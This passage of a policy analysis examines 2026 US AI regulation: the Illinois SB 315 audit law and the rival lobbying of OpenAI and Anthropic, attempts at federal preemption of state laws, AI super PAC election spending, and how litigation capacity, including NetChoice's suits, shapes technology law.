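| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

In April 2026 the two leading American AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were supporting rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield a developer from liability if its model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, provided the developer had published a safety plan and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes an Anthropic official who called this a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB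 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

Both companies hired lobbyists in the state capital, Springfield, and took part in private negotiations with senators. By mid-May both had endorsed SB 315. OpenAI now told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield in SB 3444, and that some people had mistaken its silence on that clause for approval. As Transformer points out, this is hard to reconcile with the statement by SB 3444's sponsor that the bill was "an initiative of OpenAI".

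SB 315 leaves out the child-protection duties. Its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, had earlier sponsored a bill that included them. She told Moore (2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*) that she switched bills because of "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations. SB 315 is stricter than the laws in California and New York, but this omission makes it weaker in one respect than the bill Anthropic had supported a month earlier.

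The opposition came mainly from trade groups and investors. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) lists NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) among the bill's opponents. They argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or safety standards. This was a reasonable concern, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, shared it. He said nothing in the first version would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor.

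Senators responded with amendments that specified who could carry out an audit and what it should cover, protected companies' confidential information, and postponed the audits to 2028. The amendments also made clear that the bill created no new civil liability. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that they followed recommendations and requests from the state's emergency management agency, the safety group Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. This is better evidence than California's records provide, although Schweikert does not say who asked for which change.

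The American Innovators Network objected to the bill's cost for start-ups with few or no lawyers. This argument is weak for now, because the bill's threshold is $500 million in revenue and a company of that size can afford lawyers. The group's director, Jeremy Kudon, replied that the AI industry is growing so fast that $500 million will soon not be much revenue. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5, the House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

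The split within the industry is probably the most important reason Illinois went further. New York legislators heard that a strict law would drive AI companies away, whereas in Illinois two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits said they supported the bill. A split like this makes the sides more evenly matched, as they were on most of the 98 federal issues.

Several other conditions helped the bill. Most of its duties already applied to the same developers in California, so the extra cost was small. Anthropic had recently restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and supporters cited Mythos as proof that the danger was real. Pritzker was friendlier to the bill than Hochul had been to the RAISE Act. An Illinois governor can send a bill back with specific changes, but Pritzker signed this one unchanged.

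Auditors check only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project said that a company could pass an audit and still release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The NYU centre adds that some companies' frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, a company cannot break a promise that it "may" consult outside experts. These limits may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic could accept a duty that trade groups fought.

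### What each developer lobbied for

The positions of the leading developers differed from bill to bill.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it | Opposed SB 3444; supported SB 3261, then SB 315 |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not support it publicly | Supported SB 3444, then SB 315 |
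| Google and Meta | Opposed it | Did not support it publicly | Members of NetChoice and CCIA, which opposed SB 315 |

Anthropic supported some form of regulation in every case, but it also asked for a weaker SB 1047 and for amendments in Illinois. A count of bills supported and opposed would not show these requests. OpenAI consistently preferred a single national standard and described its support for state laws as a way to move toward one while Congress did nothing. Pursuing a single standard can make state laws stronger or weaker, depending on which text other states copy. In New York, matching California's law meant a smaller fine and no release ban.

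SB 315 exempts the smallest rivals from audits, so the theory that large firms support rules to burden their rivals does not explain these positions well. The theory might still apply to middle-sized competitors, because an audit would cost a company with revenue just over $500 million a larger share of its revenue than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI's change of position in May could reflect a new view of the risks or a judgement about what the legislature would pass. The company was also distancing itself from Leading the Future, the super PAC that had attacked Bores, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the super PAC's main donors. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, also endorsed SB 315, but only after it had passed.

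## Election spending and the campaign for a federal law overriding the states

A developer that fails to block a testing requirement in one state can ask Congress to override it. A single federal law could preempt safety-oriented rules in every state. The Trump administration, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the AI industry have sought such a law since 2025, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Meanwhile, AI investors, developers and safety donors spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections that decided who will vote on the next attempt.

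### Why one federal law can be worth many state campaigns

Suppose 20 states consider the testing duty, and a developer spends $2 million opposing it in each. If the developer has an 80 per cent chance of winning each fight, and the results are independent, its chance of winning all 20 is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent. Because it trains one model for the whole country, it has to run the tests even if only one state requires them. It would therefore spend $40 million and almost certainly still have to run the tests. If the same $40 million gave it a 30 per cent chance of a federal law overriding all the states, the federal campaign would be a much better use of the money.

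Existing law is easier to defend than to change. This would protect a federal override of state laws once Congress had passed it, but it also makes an override hard to pass, even for a well-funded challenger.

The effect of federal preemption on safety rules depends on its form. Congress can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. It can also impose a moratorium, which stops states from enforcing their laws and creates no federal duty in their place. A ceiling that required good tests everywhere might protect people better than strict laws in a few states, but a moratorium would leave people with less protection than before.

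There are good arguments for a single national rule. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump objected to "50 different regulatory regimes" that make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. If a start-up needs $20,000 of legal advice on each law, it would spend $1 million on 50 state laws rather than $20,000 on one federal law, whether or not the state laws make anyone safer. Companies also sell AI models nationally, so a strict law in California affects customers in Ohio who cannot vote for California's legislators. Federal agencies also know more than any state about some of the gravest risks, such as biological weapons.

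For frontier developers, however, the extra cost is much smaller than it would be with 50 unrelated sets of rules. The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar, so a developer that meets the strictest version of a duty will usually satisfy the other states too. That wouldn't work where two laws conflict, but these three mostly differ in how strict they are. States can also try an idea, such as Illinois's audits, before the whole country adopts it.

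Some state officials want national rules as well. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Much of the dispute is therefore about what a federal law would require and what states could still do.

### Two attempts to attach preemption to larger bills

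In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium included no federal safety duties. OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws that March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The New York Times* that the moratorium was too blunt. According to EPIC, 40 attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators also opposed it.

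In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and other supporters probably did the same because they knew they had lost. But it shows that the moratorium's supporters could not hold a majority together, even though their party controlled both houses and the White House.

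Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly supported the idea, but opponents in both parties objected again, and negotiators left it out of the bill in early December.

Attaching preemption to a budget or defence bill puts pressure on members who dislike preemption, because they would have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. Party leaders largely decide what goes into such bills, so the method favours organisations with good contacts among those leaders. Both attempts failed after the proposals attracted wide attention, as the theory of quiet politics would predict. The method might have worked better for a short clause that nobody noticed.

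### The executive order and the Justice Department

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025, within days of the second failure. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, so he told federal officials to use powers they already had:

- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states on the list would lose access to some broadband funding.
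- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Trump's advisers would draft a preemption bill that left alone state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

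The FCC standard could affect safety rules most, because it might replace the incident reports and published safety plans that states require. But the FCC's deadline depended on the Commerce Department's list, which was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The list was still unpublished when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that spring.

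The administration first went to court against a state AI law in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to block Colorado's AI Act, the only state law that Trump's order singled out, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional discrimination while exempting algorithms meant to increase diversity.

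Colorado's attorney general then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case because legislators might replace the law, which they did in May. According to LawFuel, the court has paused enforcement of both laws until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state has written its detailed rules.

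The lawsuit may have hurried Colorado's legislators, but they were already trying to revise the act. The Justice Department's support gave xAI an ally with far more lawyers than most companies have. In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law, so neither directly threatens the testing and reporting duties in other states.

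According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a federal proposal against state AI laws in July still focused on Colorado's original act, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

After the two failures, supporters of preemption increasingly offered federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. The White House proposed a legislative framework in March 2026. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

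The three-year limit is a concession because the states would regain their powers when the override expired, unless its supporters won another vote. With a permanent override, safety groups would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. But three years is a long time in AI, and a state might find it hard to revive a law that companies had not followed for that long.

By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass anything on AI before the elections except a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). On 29 September the White House instead announced a voluntary agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,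 according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

If the companies keep to the accord, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audits. But a voluntary promise is easier to abandon than a law, and the accord does not override any state's rules. It could still help the campaign for preemption, because companies can now argue that state audits would duplicate an existing national system.

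In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

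Anthropic had supported the state safety laws in California and Illinois, so a broad override could have cancelled rules it had helped to pass. Its bill suggests that the large developers disagree more about what a national law should require than about whether to have one. The critics saw the draft early only because somebody leaked it, and their success in getting a promise of new wording shows the value of early access.

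### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI money in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

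Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic donated to the related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. This condition has limited effect if the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for advocacy and other donors' money for elections.

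Smaller groups joined both sides. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, which supports AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger rules. On the other side, Innovation Council Action wanted a single national framework, as Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. A conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

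AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The watchdog group argues that this money drowns out ordinary voters. The total includes donations from both Anthropic and Leading the Future's supporters, so it does not measure donations made to support preemption.

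The super PACs spent less than half that amount directly on campaigns. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, the technology writer Molly White (2026) counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million Republicans, although the Trump administration was leading the campaign for preemption. Both networks have an arm for each party, and much of the money went into Democratic primaries.

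Some of the money was hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. He lost in June to another state legislator, Micah Lasher.

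More of this money supported Bores than opposed him, so the spending was not simply the industry punishing a legislator for regulating it. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures add up to slightly more than Sledge's total, but even if that total is right and Public First spent only about $13 million, it outspent Leading the Future by more than 60 per cent.

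Bores may have lost because of the attacks, because voters preferred Lasher, or because the scale of his own supporters' spending put some voters off, and one primary is not enough to tell which. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear defeat for AI regulation. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

### The November results

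In the general election, Leading the Future was much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. At about the same time, Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash.

White reports that 72 per cent of spending went to competitive contests, which seems to contradict this. But her figure includes primaries and combines AI groups with cryptocurrency groups, which spent $64 million on one Senate race in Ohio.

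The table shows some of the races in which AI groups took a side. The amounts come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI spending | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
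| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |

Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, but this does not show that the advertising had no effect. It was a Democratic wave year in which the party won both houses of Congress, and the results were a little over four percentage points better for Democrats than public information had suggested, according to Yglesias (2026) in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*. If a Republican was level in the polls and AI advertising improved her margin by one point, a four-point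 swing against her would mean that she lost by three points instead of four.

Public First's success in Colorado is weak evidence that support for AI safety wins elections, because Evans was a Republican in a competitive district, and many such candidates lost without any AI group opposing them.

There is better evidence that candidates saw industry money as a weakness in their opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies, and many of the advertisements were about data centres and the cost of living. Campaigns presumably paid for the advertisements because they expected them to work,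 but that does not show that the advertisements changed the results.

### The cryptocurrency precedent

The AI networks copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. That industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a large fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules and supported friendly candidates in both parties.

| | Crypto, 2024 | Crypto, 2026 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
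| Total spending | $132.9 million | $170.5 million | $79 million |
| House and Senate seats | 67 | 100 | 68 |
| Largest race | Ohio Senate, $40.1 million | Ohio Senate, $64 million | New York 12th District, about $21 million on both sides |
| Result | Sherrod Brown, whom crypto opposed, lost | Brown won | Alex Bores lost |

Brown, a Democrat who had chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was the industry's most important target. Fairshake claimed credit for his defeat in 2024. But Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate, losing by less than four points while Trump won Ohio by about 11. In 2026 the industry spent over $20 million more against him, and he won. The political mood seems to have mattered more than the money in both years.

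A Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same 74 favourites and chose sides by coin toss in the other 18 would expect to win 83 of the 92, or 90 per cent, even if its money had no effect.

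Backing candidates who are sure to win can still be worthwhile. In 2026 crypto groups spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. The money probably wasn't meant to change who won, but it could reward members for past votes and help the industry get meetings later, as donating did in the experiment with congressional offices.

After the 2024 elections, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, a digital currency law that the crypto industry wanted, with votes from both parties. The election spending may have led to this, but the new president also supported the industry, and some Democrats thought having rules was better than having none. The AI networks have a harder task because AI companies and their investors were funding both sides, whereas crypto companies faced no opponent with a comparable election fund. In the contest model, a side with a well-funded opponent has to spend more and wins less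 often.

### Changing votes without changing seats

A super PAC can influence legislators it never targets. Suppose 40 members of Congress are considering sponsoring the testing duty, and a super PAC can afford to spend $8 million against each of two of them. Each member then has a 5 per cent risk of being attacked. If ten decide that the bill is not worth the risk, it loses a quarter of its possible sponsors. The super PAC spends at most $16 million, and it might achieve the same result without spending anything if legislators know it has the money.

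Because election results cannot show whether the attacks on Bores deterred other legislators, researchers would do better to compare who sponsored AI bills before and after the attacks began. If there was a deterrent effect, sponsorship should have fallen most among members who expected a close primary, since a few million dollars could do them the most harm. Researchers would also have to allow for the growing public interest in AI, which gave legislators a reason to sponsor more bills.

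There is little direct evidence so far that the super PACs' spending has intimidated state officials. The suggestion that Leading the Future frightened Governor Hochul was a guess, and Illinois legislators passed a stricter law than New York's the same year the network was attacking Bores. White argues that the super PACs' power depends on fear, and that their losses in November have reduced it. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the year's elections, more than twice what it spent against Bores.

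### Preemption in the next Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so a moratorium without federal safety duties now has little chance. Many members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but Trump can veto them, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono thinks this could lead to a light federal law that deals with the main concerns (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Smith also considers a federal standard possible, but does not expect the elections to end the differences between state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

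The obvious bargain would give Democrats federal safety duties for developers and give the White House and the industry some preemption of state laws. Companies could get their national law despite their losses in November, but they would have to accept more regulation. Whether the bargain weakened safety rules would depend on details that few voters will follow. Developers would have fewer legal duties than before if Congress overrode Illinois's audit requirement and relied on the voluntary accord instead, but more if it required audits nationwide and let states add to them.

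## Litigation resources and court challenges to technology laws

While Congress debates whether to override the state AI laws, a company that objects to one of them can ask a judge to strike it down. A single judge can suspend a law that a legislature passed unanimously, and the suspension may last for years. But the company needs enough legal capacity to bring the case and keep it going.

### Repeat players

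*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) is the best-known account of why legal capacity matters. It distinguishes one-shotters, who are rarely in court, such as the victim of a car accident, from repeat players, who are there often, such as the insurance company. A typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and enough money to pursue its long-term interests.

The insurer wrote the contract and kept the records. Its lawyers have handled hundreds of similar claims and may know the court's staff. It has a reputation to protect, so people believe it when it threatens to fight. It can also lose one case without much damage, while the victim may have to accept a low offer because she cannot risk getting nothing.

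Repeat players can also try to change the law. An insurer can settle cases it expects to produce a bad precedent and take to judgment those most likely to produce a good one. The victim has no reason to care about later cases, so she should accept the settlement. Over time, precedents should therefore favour repeat players. The US government's lawyers chose their cases this way. Galanter cites research showing that they took only a tenth of their appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while their opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 per cent of the appeals it brought.

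Galanter called his argument speculative and noted an exception. A one-shotter who will never deal with the other side again can fight as hard as she likes without fear of reprisals. He also argued that weaker parties can organise and become repeat players, a point that *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* emphasises. A civil-liberties group that brings dozens of cases about one right chooses its cases much as an insurer does.

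### How often the stronger side wins

Most tests of Galanter's theory use appeals, where judges usually uphold the earlier decision. A party that mostly defends decisions it has already won will have a good record even if its lawyers are poor. To allow for this, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, calculated each party's "net advantage", which is the percentage of its own appeals that it wins minus the percentage that its opponents win when they appeal against it. City and state governments won 48.2 per cent of their appeals and their opponents won 36.4 per cent, giving the governments a net advantage of 11.8 points.

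Wheeler and colleagues sampled 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Stronger parties won 42.0 per cent of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8 per cent of theirs against stronger ones. The 5.2-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

Later studies found larger gaps in the federal appeals courts. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) reports the results of an earlier study by Songer and Sheehan, which covered three of these courts in 1986. It then extends the test to all the federal appeals courts from 1925 to 1988.

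| Net advantage, in percentage points | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Three federal appeals courts, 1986 | All federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | – | +45.1 | +25.6 |
| Business | +3.1 | +1.6 | −2.8 |
| Individuals | −1.5 | −18.2 | −12.6 |

Businesses did better than individuals in every column, but the federal government did far better than either. A company that challenges a technology law is suing a government, and in the 1925–1988 data, state and local governments had a net advantage of 21.2 points over businesses. On this evidence, a technology company that sues a state faces a stronger repeat player than itself.

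That conclusion needs some caution because "business" in these studies covers everything from a family firm to a railway. When Wheeler and colleagues looked only at railways, banks, manufacturers and insurers, these businesses did about as well as the governments they faced. Most of the cases were also ordinary disputes over things like taxes, injuries and labour relations, whereas a trade association that challenges new laws can pick the ones with the weakest legal basis.

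Governments may also win because the law favours them or because judges defer to them. However, small towns had a slightly negative net advantage in state supreme courts while larger governments did well, which suggests that size matters too. In *Party Capability and the US Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and Bowie combined case data with interviews with more than 60 appeals judges, and found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who contribute to their success. But resources are only part of the explanation. In *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts*, Brace and Hall examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996, and found that the context in which a court works strongly affects how weaker parties fare.

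### Business in the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court has become much more favourable to business. *How Business Fares in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2013) found that business won 38 per cent of 1,759 cases against other kinds of party between 1946 and 2011. *A Century of Business in the Supreme Court, 1920–2020* (Epstein and Gulati, 2022) found a similar average of 41 per cent, but with a large rise at the end of the period. Business won 29 per cent of its cases under Chief Justice Earl Warren in the 1950s and 1960s, and 63 per cent under John Roberts from 2005 to 2020.

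Business's win rate rose partly because businesses brought more of the appeals, 35 per cent in the 1946–1968 cases and 65 per cent in those from 2005 to 2011. The party that asks the Supreme Court to hear a case usually has a better chance of winning, because the justices often take cases they want to reverse. This change explains roughly 30 per cent of the increase. The rest came from higher win rates both when business appealed and when its opponents did.

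Better-funded lawyers are probably not the main reason for the rise, since business was already much richer than most of its opponents in the 1960s. Sheehan, Mishler and Songer (1992), in *Ideology, Status, and the Differential Success of Direct Parties*, found that litigants' success in the Supreme Court followed the justices' ideology, and that those with more resources did not consistently do better. Poor people did better before liberal courts and businesses before conservative ones.

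Counting wins also means giving every case equal weight and assuming that business has a single interest. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a generic drug maker that challenges a testing requirement promoted by makers of patented drugs. If the generic maker loses, the case counts as a defeat for business, even though large drug companies have won. The same could happen if a small AI developer challenged a testing requirement that a large one supported.

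### What settlement hides

Most disputes never reach a judgment, and those that do are unusual. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. As Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model, the two sides go to trial only if they disagree enough about who will win. Let P be the plaintiff's estimate of her own chance and D the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance. They go to trial if

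P − D > (money saved by settling) / (amount at stake).

Suppose $10 million is at stake and a settlement would save the two sides a total of $1 million in legal costs. They will go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than ten percentage points. In a close case, a modest difference in how they read the facts might lead the plaintiff to estimate her chance at 50 per cent and the defendant to put it at 16 per cent, so they go to trial. In a one-sided case, the same difference might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 per cent, so they settle. Most cases that go to trial are therefore close, whatever the mix of close and one-sided disputes overall.

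A win rate can hide a large difference in legal capacity. In a hypothetical example, 20 states propose technology laws that a trade association dislikes. Eight states expect to lose in court and soften their laws. The association expects to lose against another six and doesn't sue them. It sues the remaining six and wins three cases. Its win rate is 50 per cent, although it has changed or blocked 11 of the 20 laws. If it hires better lawyers, perhaps 12 states will soften their laws, the association won't sue two, and it will again win three of the six cases that reach judgment. It will then have changed or blocked 15 laws, but its win rate will still be 50 per cent.

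Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of all trials under certain conditions. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for that prediction, but strong support for the more basic point that tried cases are not a random sample. The model also predicts that the side with more at stake will win more often, and the evidence partly confirms this. A repeat player that worries about precedent has more at stake than the sum in dispute. In an earlier paper, *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), Klerman and Lee show that win rates can still provide some information, because selection reduces the effect of a change in the law on them without removing it.

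States also settle differently from companies. A state can rewrite the challenged law or promise not to enforce part of it, but it usually cannot pay a trade association to drop a constitutional claim. A researcher who looks only at judgments will miss these revisions and promises.

### A threat that changes a rule without a lawsuit

Galanter counted threats to sue as part of litigation. To see how a threat can work, suppose the agency in charge of the imagined testing duty can write a strict rule or a mild one. A strict rule that survives is worth 100 to the agency, and a mild rule, which nobody will challenge, is worth 60. If the agency issues the strict rule, a trade association will sue, and the defence will cost the agency 10 whether it wins or loses. If the agency loses, it has no rule.

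Let p be the association's chance of winning. The strict rule is then worth 100 × (1 − p) − 10 to the agency. If the association would win half the time, the strict rule is worth 50 − 10 = 40, so the agency chooses the mild one. If the association would win one time in five, the strict rule is worth 80 − 10 = 70, and the agency issues it. The agency chooses the mild rule once p passes 30 per cent.

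The association can also get the mild rule without improving its chance of winning. If it would win one time in five but could make the defence cost 25 instead of 10, the strict rule would be worth only 55. It might raise the cost by demanding documents, hiring more expert witnesses or suing in several courts. A small agency with a few lawyers is most vulnerable to this.

A threat to sue has to be believable. Suppose a strict rule costs each of ten developers $3 million, and a lawsuit costs $2 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success. A single developer would expect to save $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the lawsuit, so it would not sue. An association acting for all ten would expect to save $15 million, so it would. This is Olson's argument about small groups applied to courts. An association that frequently sues also often has a reputation that makes its threat more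 convincing.

If the agency chooses the mild rule to avoid a lawsuit, no case appears in the court records, and the comment file may show only that the agency changed its mind. Evidence would have to come from internal memos or from officials willing to explain the choice. The result is not necessarily bad. If the strict rule went beyond what the law allows, the threat of a lawsuit has kept the agency within its powers, which is one purpose of judicial review. Unequal capacity becomes a problem when the challenger's chance of winning, or the agency's costs, depends more on money than on the legal merits. *A Classic at 25*, a later essay on Galanter's work, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why powerful groups do so well. Rules that agencies are afraid to write would be one example of an advantage gained without a court victory.

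### NetChoice's challenges to state laws

The clearest repeat player in technology law is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. By November 2026, a menu on its website's page for *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) listed 27 cases against 18 states and the city of Chicago. Most of the cases concern children's use of social media. Some of the laws require parental consent or age checks, while others restrict features such as personalised feeds or require warnings.

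NetChoice relies mainly on the First Amendment. It argues that minors have a right to read and post lawful material, and that age checks also burden adults, who may have to show identification before speaking anonymously. It opposes warning labels by arguing that a state cannot force a company to deliver the state's message. Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group* reports that NetChoice told a federal court that Minnesota's mental health warnings would make companies "mouthpieces" for the state. NetChoice made the same argument when it sued New York on 13 November 2026. It also often argues that a law is too vague for companies to know whether it covers them.

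NetChoice's list does not give outcomes. The table shows nine rulings from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Law | Ruling | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Arkansas: parental consent for minors' accounts | Trial judge permanently blocked it | NetChoice |
| June 2025 | Tennessee: parental consent | Trial judge refused to suspend it | State |
| June 2025 | Georgia: parental consent | Trial judge suspended it | NetChoice |
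| August 2025 | Mississippi: age checks and parental consent | Supreme Court left it in force during the case | State |
| September 2025 | California: limits on "addictive" feeds for minors | Appeals court left most of it in force | Mostly state |
| November 2025 | Florida: no accounts for children under 14 | Appeals court let it take effect during the case | State |
| December 2025 | Louisiana: age checks and parental consent | Trial judge permanently blocked it | NetChoice |
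| June 2026 | Ohio: limits on minors' use of social media | Appeals court ruled for the state | State |
| June 2026 | Florida: limits on content moderation | Trial judge ruled for neither side before trial | Neither |

Five of these nine rulings favored the states, three favored NetChoice, and one favored neither. Among the eight that favored a side, NetChoice won three of the four in trial courts and lost, at least mostly, all four in higher courts. Nine rulings are too few to establish a trend, and five of them decided only whether a law could be in effect during the lawsuit. In the Mississippi case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but agreed to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that it would suffer enough harm in the meantime.

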